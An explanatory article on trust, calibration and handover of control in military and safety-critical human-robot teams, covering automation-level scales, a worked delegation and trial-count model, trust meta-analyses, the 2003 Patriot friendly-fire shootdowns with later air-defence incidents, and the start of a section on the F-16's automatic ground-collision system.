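# Trust and the handover of control in military and safety-critical human-robot teams

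## What it means to trust a robot with a task

A semi-autonomous robot carries out parts of a task without step-by-step human commands, within limits people set. For example, a tracked robot might drive itself up to a suspect package and then wait for a soldier to steer its arm, or an aircraft might fly its own route to a destination that a remote pilot picks. Armed forces, transport companies and rescue services use such machines to reach places that people cannot enter safely and to take on work that would otherwise overload a human crew. People and robots form a human-robot team when their tasks depend on one another and serve a shared goal.

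Before a job starts, someone in a human-robot team has to decide which parts of it to give the robot. This person rarely understands the robot fully, cannot watch it every second, and stands to lose if it fails. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem as a question of trust since the 1980s, at first mostly with autopilots and industrial control systems. Robots differ from those systems in that they move around, many of them resemble people or animals, and they act at a distance from whoever is in charge. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether these differences change how people trust.

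Two reported cases from the US military show how widely attitudes to robots can differ. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Another robot, SWORD, went to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. Whether either group had the right attitude depends on what its robot could actually do.

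### Trust, reliance and competence

Hancock's team took its definition of trust from Lee and See (2004). *Trust in Automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because there is nothing to trust if the outcome is certain, and a person with nothing to lose has no reason to care.

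In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important, and "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), note that vulnerability is part of both this older definition and Lee and See's. The two differ in the clause about monitoring. A safety operator with a hand on the stop button can monitor and control the robot, so under the 1995 definition the measure of that operator's trust is what they would accept without the button. Military and rescue teams nearly always have some way to stop the robot, at least at the start of a mission, so Lee and See's wording fits their situation more easily.

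Trust is a feeling, while reliance is an action, such as leaving the task to the robot. The two often go together. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes trust in automated cars as a link between the properties of the system and the driver's choice of who drives. But people can also rely on a robot without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. A soldier may rely on a robot they distrust because they were ordered to, or because the alternative is to walk up to the bomb. A driver may trust the car and still prefer to steer. *Trust in automation* argues that trust guides reliance most when the machine is too complex, or the circumstances too unforeseen, for anybody to understand it completely. Most situations in which people want a robot are like this.

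Task competence is how reliably the robot does a given task under given conditions. The definition includes conditions because a robot that crosses dry gravel without trouble may get stuck in wet clay. Its competence can therefore be judged only for a specific task and terrain.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's competence at the task. Trust above that level is called overtrust, and trust below it is called undertrust. Calibrated trust is useful even when the robot is mediocre, because teammates who know that it struggles around certain obstacles can watch it closely there and attend to their own work elsewhere. Transparency, the extent to which a robot shows what it is doing, why, and its confidence in the result, helps people calibrate their trust.

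More trust is therefore not always better, though much writing on robots treats it as the goal. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated mixed teams and found that trust and task success could diverge. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust score, 73.2, although the team succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust score, 38.2. No people took part, so these numbers follow from the model's updating rules and are not evidence about real operators. They do show that a high trust score alone does not indicate whether the trust is deserved.

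### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses for poorly judged reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They also used the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people working with it.

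Lee and See defined misuse more precisely as unknowingly violating an assumption on which the automation depends. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995. Its autopilot was competent as long as it had a position fix, but the crew kept relying on it after the navigation system lost its satellite signal. A related hazard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

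Nobody can tell whether a refusal to use a robot is disuse without an independent measure of what the robot could do, and accounts from the field seldom include one. Hancock's team offer SWORD as an example of disuse because soldiers had the robot and left it idle. Yet they also report that the robot had malfunctioned and moved without warning. If it was as erratic as the soldiers believed, leaving it idle was good judgement rather than disuse.

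Reliance also comes in degrees. Lee and See describe it as switching automation on and off to keep the discussion simple, but they acknowledge that real systems have many modes and that people rely on them partially.

### Levels of automation, and who is in the loop

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of those degrees in 1978. It has ten levels, which later authors have reworded many times. In outline:

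| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation after approval | Approves each action |
| 6 | Acts after a set delay | Can veto during the delay |
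| 7 | Acts, then reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program calls for it | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Acts and takes no input | Nothing |

Two military phrases correspond to steps on this ladder. A person is "in the loop" when they must approve each action, as at level 5. A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts unless a human stops it, as at level 6, or during any longer action that someone can still abort. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that if the operator is distracted and does nothing, the robot goes ahead instead of waiting.

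Requiring a person to approve a robot's recommendation protects against error only if the person checks the recommendation before agreeing to it. A veto protects against error only if the delay before the robot acts is long enough for the person to notice, understand and react, so someone with two seconds to assess a complicated situation is on the loop in name only.

A single autonomy rating for a whole robot also hides differences between its functions. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A reconnaissance drone may have very high autonomy in gathering and analysing information but low autonomy in choosing an action. Some systems also have variable autonomy, meaning that the robot's share of control changes during a mission.

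The people around the robot also have different roles. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), a longer report on their study for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists five, taken from a dissertation by J. Wang. A person can supervise the robot and step in when necessary, operate it continuously, repair or program it, work beside it as a peer, or be a bystander. Bystanders bear part of the risk and may get in the robot's way, although nobody asked them whether they trusted it.

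### When to delegate

Whoever hands over a task makes a comparison, whether or not they write it down. On one side is what can be expected to go wrong if the robot does it. On the other is what can be expected to go wrong if a person does it, together with what it costs to use the person: time, fatigue, exposure to danger, and other work left undone. If an error costs the same whoever makes it, the rule is to delegate when

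robot error rate × loss < human error rate × loss + human cost.

Suppose an error means a loss of 100 units, a person errs 5% of the time, and having the person do the task uses up 5 units of work. The expected loss with the person is then 5 from errors plus 5 from the work, or 10 in total. The robot's expected loss is 100 times its error rate, so it is worth using only if it errs less than 10% of the time. On a familiar site, where it errs 2% of the time, its expected loss is 2, and the robot is the better choice. On an unfamiliar site, where the same robot errs 20% of the time, its expected loss is 20, and the person is the better choice. The person and the stakes are the same on both sites, so the decision changes only because the robot is less competent on the unfamiliar one.

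Dividing both sides by the loss shows what the robot has to beat:

robot error rate < human error rate + human cost ÷ loss.

A robot can err more often than a person and still be worth using, provided the difference in their error rates is less than the human cost divided by the loss from an error. In the example, that margin is 5 percentage points. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the margin shrinks to half a point and the robot must err less than 5.5% of the time. If the loss is only 20, a robot that errs nearly 30% of the time is still worth using. When the loss is large, the robot must therefore be almost as reliable as the person, unless the human cost rises too. It does rise in bomb disposal, where it includes the risk of losing the person sent, so a clumsy robot can be the right choice.

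In the same example, bad calibration increases the expected loss when it leads the commander to the wrong choice. A commander who believes the robot errs 2% of the time, when it actually errs 20% of the time, delegates the task and has an expected loss of 20 units instead of the 10 from using a person. This overtrust adds 10 units per task. A commander who makes the opposite mistake gives the task to a person and has an expected loss of 10 units instead of 2, so undertrust adds 8. A misjudgement adds no loss if the believed and actual error rates are on the same side of the threshold. If the robot errs 8% of the time and the commander believes it errs 2% of the time, delegating is still correct. Calibration therefore needs to be most precise near the threshold.

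Most real teams supervise their robots, which changes the comparison. Suppose a person watches the robot on the unfamiliar site, at a loss of 2, and catches three quarters of its errors before they do harm. The uncaught errors now add a loss of 5, so the total is 7, and the robot passes the comparison it failed without supervision. If the supervisor catches only half of the errors, the total is 12 and the robot fails again. It breaks even when the supervisor catches 60% of them. A weak robot under supervision can therefore be a reasonable choice, but this depends on the supervisor's attention, which overtrust reduces.

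The rule is incomplete. A robot's typical error may be worse than a person's, in which case the comparison needs a different loss for each. The rule also uses averages, which suit a task that comes up hundreds of times better than one whose failure ends the campaign. And comparing losses cannot settle who should answer for the harm. Still, the rule does show that nobody can delegate sensibly without an estimate of the robot's error rate on this task, in these conditions.

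### How much evidence the judgement needs

That estimate usually comes from a run of trials. A team that sees the robot succeed in 20 out of 20 trials becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

A robot with error rate p completes n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which n error-free trials would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 trials this is about 14%, so a robot that completes all 20 without an error might still err more often than the 10% that the worked example allows. A robot that errs exactly 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without an error.

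| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The team needs 29 trials without an error before the upper bound on the robot's error rate falls below 10%. With no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the robot makes one error, the team needs 46 trials in all to bring the bound below 10%. If an error costs 1,000, so that the robot must err less than 5.5% of the time, the team needs 53 trials without an error. The tasks with the highest stakes therefore require the most trials, and they are often the hardest to rehearse.

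This reasoning holds only if the trials resemble the mission, because the formula treats each mission as another draw from the same distribution. If the team ran its 29 trials on the familiar site, they support a bound for that site but don't reduce the uncertainty about the unfamiliar one, and two hundred more trials in the same place wouldn't either. Trials can also fail to be independent. Ten runs on one afternoon, over the same stretch of ground and in the same light, provide less evidence than ten independent runs.

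Pooling results from different sites does not solve the problem, because a good average can hide the one setting where the robot should not be used. Suppose that four missions in five are on familiar ground, where the robot's error rate is 2%, and the fifth is on unfamiliar ground, where it is 20%. The overall error rate is 5.6%, well below the threshold, and someone who sees only that figure will send the robot everywhere, with an average loss of 5.6. Sending the robot to familiar sites and a person to the others reduces the average loss to 3.6.

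### What people's trust responds to

Few operators compute a bound. They form an impression, and it matters whether that impression depends on the robot's performance or on something else, such as its looks. Hancock's team set out to measure this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

Hancock and colleagues found few usable studies. From an initial 168 articles, they dropped 78 that dealt with trust in something other than a robot, 42 without empirical data, and 29 empirical papers, most of which had not measured trust as an outcome. This left 19 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten reported correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely trust varies with another factor. Eleven reported experimental differences (d), which measure the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By the convention the team used, an r of about 0.25 or a d of about 0.5 is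 a medium effect.

| Factor | Correlation r (studies) | Experimental d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Performance includes reliability, failure rate and false alarms. Robot attributes include appearance, personality and how close the robot stands. Human factors include expertise and personality, and environmental factors include the team and the type of task. Performance ranked highest among the separate factors on both measures, and Hancock and colleagues concluded that it is the largest current influence on how much people trust a robot.

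The correlation of 0.34 between robots' performance and people's trust in them is moderately good news for anyone who wants calibrated trust, since it means that people attend to the right thing. But performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. The correlation also does not show that trust is calibrated, because people could trust reliable robots more than unreliable ones and still trust all of them too much.

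The figures beneath the headline result are also fragile. The experimental figure for performance rests on only two studies, as the paper warns. The figure of −0.02 for human factors also rests on two, which found +0.01 and −0.88, so we can learn almost nothing from it about whether people differ. Among the five correlational studies of performance, sampling error explained only about 3% of the spread in results. Either unidentified conditions made a large difference, or there were too few studies. The paper also has a small inconsistency in its account of the environment correlation, where the text says the confidence interval includes zero but the table gives it as 0.02 to 0.20.

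A deeper limit is that nearly all of the studies asked people for only one rating, after a single interaction. Nobody's life depended on the robot. The Army report calls the data "only weakly diagnostic of what warfighters do in the real world". The pooled studies mostly recorded what people said about a robot, which can differ from what they do with it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the 2011 analysis from robots to all automation, using 30 studies of group differences and 16 of correlations. Factors in the automation again had the strongest association with trust, with a correlation of 0.41 and a group difference of 0.53 on a measure close to d. Human factors, which had looked negligible in 2011, showed a group difference almost as large (0.49), though their correlation was still low (0.16). The earlier null result probably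 reflected a shortage of studies.

In 2021, Hancock and a partly new team updated the earlier work in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, which confirmed the three broad categories and identified further significant factors within each. According to the summary in *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults and assistive robots, the robot's performance and attributes still affected trust more than human factors did. The update added people's expectations of the robot's performance and their satisfaction with the interaction to the human factors that predict trust.

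McKenna and colleagues followed up the 2011 analysis separately, with studies from January 2011 to June 2020. From 5,309 records they could use 21 studies, which gave 36 effects and an average of 0.33 after they removed outliers. They sorted the studies by the kind of vulnerability involved and found the largest average effect, 0.49, where people depended on a robot whose competence they did not know. They therefore advise researchers to work on robot performance. Their analysis supports this poorly, though the advice may well be sound. The average effects for the four kinds of vulnerability did not differ significantly (p = 0.53), and many experiments in the group with the largest average varied the robot's voice, gaze or remarks, not its reliability. These experiments show that such cues can change trust when people are unsure of a robot's ability. That is closer to a warning, because a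 friendly voice can raise trust without lowering the error rate.

### Three kinds of handover

A decision to delegate takes effect through a handover, which is the transfer of control over a task from human to robot or from robot to human. Handovers differ in who starts them and how much warning the receiver gets.

When a person hands control to a robot, they usually choose the moment, so they have time to check that the site resembles those where the robot has worked reliably, that its sensors work, and that its limits are set correctly. The typical mistakes are skipping these checks or leaving it unclear who is responsible for each part of the job, so that some parts are left to neither. Error rates and trial results apply at this point, while the person can still easily decline to hand over control.

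Control passes from robot to human under worse conditions than from human to robot. The robot may ask the person to take over because it has reached the limit of what it can do, or the person may step in after seeing something wrong. Either way, the task has often just become difficult, and the person may have been busy with something else. Takeover time runs from the request or need to take control until the person acts on the controls. It includes noticing, looking, working out what is happening and choosing a response. During a five-second takeover, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres with nobody effectively in charge.

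Trust affects the length of that interval. Hancock and colleagues report from earlier experiments that the less a person trusts a robot, the sooner they intervene. A person who trusts it a great deal may ignore it for long periods and then struggle to work out what is happening. But if the operator watches it constantly, their other work suffers. A supervisor who overtrusts the robot looks up late and catches fewer errors, so the catch rate falls towards the 60% at which the robot stops being worth using.

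When terrain, distance, interference or jamming cuts the radio link, control passes from the person to the robot without either of them starting the handover. The robot then does what its designers programmed for that event, which may be to stop, hold position, return to the starting point or carry on. A robot that needs approval for each action will stall, which is safe on an empty field but dangerous in the middle of a road. One that acts unless someone stops it will carry on with nobody able to stop it, so it is operating at level 10 even if its manual gives a lower level.

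So anyone judging the robot's competence has to consider how it performs alone as well as under supervision. At the unfamiliar site, the robot errs 20% of the time, and a supervisor who costs 2 catches three quarters of the errors. If the link fails for the whole of one mission in ten, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 5% to 6.5%, and the total cost of 8.5 is still lower than the human option's 10. If the link fails on more than one mission in five, the person should do the job.

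## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can detect an incoming missile, classify it and fire on it with very little help from its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. In both shootdowns, soldiers were supervising the system and could have stopped it, but they had little time and little information from other sources.

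### What the battery did and what its crew did

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a crewed control station. The radar detects objects in the sky, and a computer sorts them into types such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. The computer uses each object's flight path and other features, including its response to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically.

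What happens next depends on the mode. John Hawley, who has more than 35 years' experience of such systems, most recently as a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains the difference in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is only on the loop. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

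Hawley mainly criticizes the automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step.

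On 18 January 1991, two days before the first real missile attack on the Kuwait theatre, Patriot units began reacting to false targets. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, soldiers had no part in the decision to fire, and the units later switched to a manual mode. But one wartime Army document recorded that day's events as the interception of a Scud missile. Recording a shot at a false target as a hit gives crews a reason to trust the system more. Hawley recalls that the Army came out of the Gulf War complacent about Patriot, and by 2003 largely automatic operation was normal again.

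### Three incidents in eleven days

Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

The first shootdown happened under that self-defence rule. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a nearby Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile instantly killed both men in the Tornado, whom a press report in the AI Incident Database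 names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On the Ministry's account, the crew, not the system, decided to launch. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a US Central Command announcement reported in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. This time the human made the misclassification, mistaking the battery for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board's summary does not report how the Patriot computer classified the F-16 or how long anyone had to react. An unofficial account, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), reports that the crew was sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire and had left the radar and launcher on automatic,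 which would mean nobody was on the loop.

Pilots were already wary of their own side's Patriot batteries. Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes how aircrews tried to make a Patriot break its lock by dropping decoys, manoeuvring hard and calling radar controllers.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on 2 April. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either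 did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the official summary, military investigators instead found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The two versions suggest different remedies. Better identification might have saved White if the computer misread a real jet. But if the track was false from the start, there would have been no aircraft to answer an IFF query, and the lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm that the track was hostile.

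Hawley gives no figure for the time available on 2 April. The Army's board of inquiry judged that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight.

### What the inquiries found

US Central Command concluded that the Tornado's IFF failure had led to the misidentification. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributory factors. The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents, and its findings overlap heavily with those of the British inquiry.

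| Cause | UK inquiry, on the Tornado | Defense Science Board, on all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | Software and displays a poor match for the conditions |
| Failed identification | Fault in the Tornado's IFF, unknown to its crew; one set of IFF codes missing from the battery | Very poor performance by the encrypted IFF mode, as in many earlier exercises |
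| Missing links | Battery's communications equipment still in transit from the US; contact only by radio through a neighbouring battery | Weak data-sharing between Patriot, radar aircraft and ships |
| Training | Emphasis on reacting quickly and trusting the system; too little on false alarms | Operators trained to trust the software |
| Operating rules | Self-defence rules too weak to protect a misclassified aircraft; return route planned without regard to Patriot positions | Largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks |

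The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It also wrote that it "remains puzzled" why the military had never properly fixed an IFF weakness that exercises had exposed so often.

The IFF failure looks like the decisive cause of the Tornado's loss, since the Ministry concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The crew could hardly have known about the failure. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before take-off, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for flying with a broken IFF, but they could use it only if they knew the IFF was broken.

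The missing IFF reply was one of the features by which the computer recognised a hostile missile, and the crew relied on the same missing reply when they considered whether the computer was right, so their check added very little. The battery could have tried another IFF mode, an unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. If the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, though, that mode would have gone unanswered too. The crew needed information from outside the battery, such as a wider radar picture showing a pair of aircraft on their way home.

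### How a rare error becomes a common alarm

The Board estimated that the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries deployed, it calculated that there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in the same period.

Suppose the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat only once in 100,000 observations. Over a million observations, it produces ten false threats. If it also detects all nine real missiles, the crews see 19 threats. A crew that believes every alarm will be right 47% of the time, even though the computer classifies friendly aircraft correctly 99.999% of the time.

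Now suppose the enemy fires 900 missiles and everything else stays the same. Ten of the 910 alarms are then false, so an alarm is right 99% of the time. The automatic protocol made sense for this kind of war. The computer is equally good in both cases, but its alarms are much more trustworthy in the second. For 95% of alarms to be genuine with only nine real missiles, the error rate would have to fall to about one in two million.

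The 1-in-100,000 rate is invented, and real errors are not independent. For example, an aircraft whose IFF set has failed can look suspicious to every battery it passes. The actual record is still not reassuring, since by Hawley's count two of the eleven Patriot engagements treated as ballistic-missile engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

Patriot's anti-radiation missile labels were probably less reliable than its ballistic missile labels. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives Central Command's list of what Iraq fired, which has ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile but no anti-radiation missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every such label was false, however accurate the software. The crew that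 shot down the Tornado could not have known this in the first days of the war, but whoever set the classification criteria could have considered how likely such an attack was. The British inquiry made much the same point when it called for criteria based on the known Iraqi threat.

### Were the crews too trusting?

Hawley argues that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system uncritically. After 1991 it reduced their experience and training. Courses relied on what the Army's own board later called "rote drills", and soldiers qualified by completing procedures correctly, with little practice in judging doubtful cases. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Under those conditions people stop checking the system and easily fall into automation bias, which researchers have since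 studied in experiments with robots.

Hawley had made the argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. That is impressive, but predicting a kind of accident does not establish what caused each one, and Hawley had a long-standing position to defend. Better support comes from the two official inquiries, which both reported that crews had learned to trust the system. All of these sources, however, inferred trust from the crews' training and actions rather than measuring it.

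There is a good case for blaming the equipment instead. The Texas television station CBS-11 reported that Patriot radars had shown hundreds of false missile tracks, and that problems were evident in Kuwait before the invasion. The MIT professor Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed that the radars interfered with each other. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. When two similar radars track the same aircraft, one can pick up an echo of the other's pulse, calculate the wrong distance and display a false target, or "ghost". If there were hundreds of false tracks, crews or software must have discarded nearly all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that soldiers believed whatever appeared on the screen.

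*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such failures to earlier flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that serious testing with operators comes too late in a weapon's development for much to change.

Hawley's explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well. The Patriot crew engaged early, as they had been trained to do, and a short delay would probably have corrected the error. But with no data link and no IFF response, a more sceptical crew would have had few ways to check its doubts, and would have been waiting while what looked like a missile approached.

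Overtrust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. Keeping launchers on standby was a precaution against the automation, and the tactical director was trying to avoid firing. An order that nobody intended as a handover gave the machine control. A display showing that "ready" now meant "fire", or separate commands for the two, would have addressed that failure more directly than teaching the director to be suspicious. The fault lay in the design of the precaution, which commanders had introduced within days, during a war.

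Hawley also sees limits to what training can achieve. He writes that people are very poor at watching automation for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work. He would keep the automatic mode, because an operator approving every shot could not cope with a mass missile attack. He wants crews to learn from experience where they can trust the system and where they need to scrutinize it.

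### What changed

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before approval can come, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

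In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning covering every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado. The Ministry reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

The US Army added more oversight to its chain of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the computer's classifications and show them how. Hawley says perhaps the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But he found that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved to other posts before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

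The equipment took longer. The Defense Science Board's task force heard a briefing on Mode 5, a newer IFF standard, in February 2004. In September 2016, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, the Army began operational testing of a Patriot upgrade with improved Mode 5 capability and measures against false tracks.

### Friendly fire by air defences since 2024

Air defences have continued to hit friendly aircraft, but official findings on the causes are scarce. Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, during a Russian attack in August 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* describes conflicting press reports on whether a Patriot shot down the jet. 112.ua reported that Ukrainian investigators were withholding their conclusions until expert examinations were complete.

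Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. Those defences could include fighters as well as ground batteries, and unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. Another American aircraft caused the loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. That investigation is also open, and none of these cases yet supports a conclusion about automation.

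On 22 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook a friendly F/A-18F for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, then narrowly missed a second jet. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training with the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" from the cruiser's crew, and poor cohesion across the group as contributing factors. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of the group. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

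Investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible for the decision to shoot, but they also found faults in the automated systems that should have informed it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports repeated failures of the ship's IFF and data link. Navy officers traced part of the IFF problem to software that also affected other ships, and said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing such problems. As with the Tornado 21 years earlier, the people who depended on the IFF did not know it had failed, but this time the fault was on the side that fired.

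## The F-16 system that takes control to avoid the ground

The F-16 fighter has a system that catches one kind of pilot mistake, the reverse of the Patriot batteries, where people were supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, flies the jet clear and hands control back. The US Air Force began using it in 2014, after thirty years of development and "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to military researchers' slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021).

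Auto GCAS is designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, or fainted because a hard turn drained blood from the brain. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes of this kind. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

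Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who had fainted. They also gave so many false warnings that some pilots switched them off. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, cite a Defense Department study from 2005–06, which found that adding many ground warnings to fighters had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground.

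### What happens in an activation

Throughout the flight, the system tracks the jet's position on a digital terrain map. It predicts the jet's path, builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map and compares the two. The prediction accounts for how sharply the jet could pull away, so the system can leave the pilot in control for as long as an escape is still possible.

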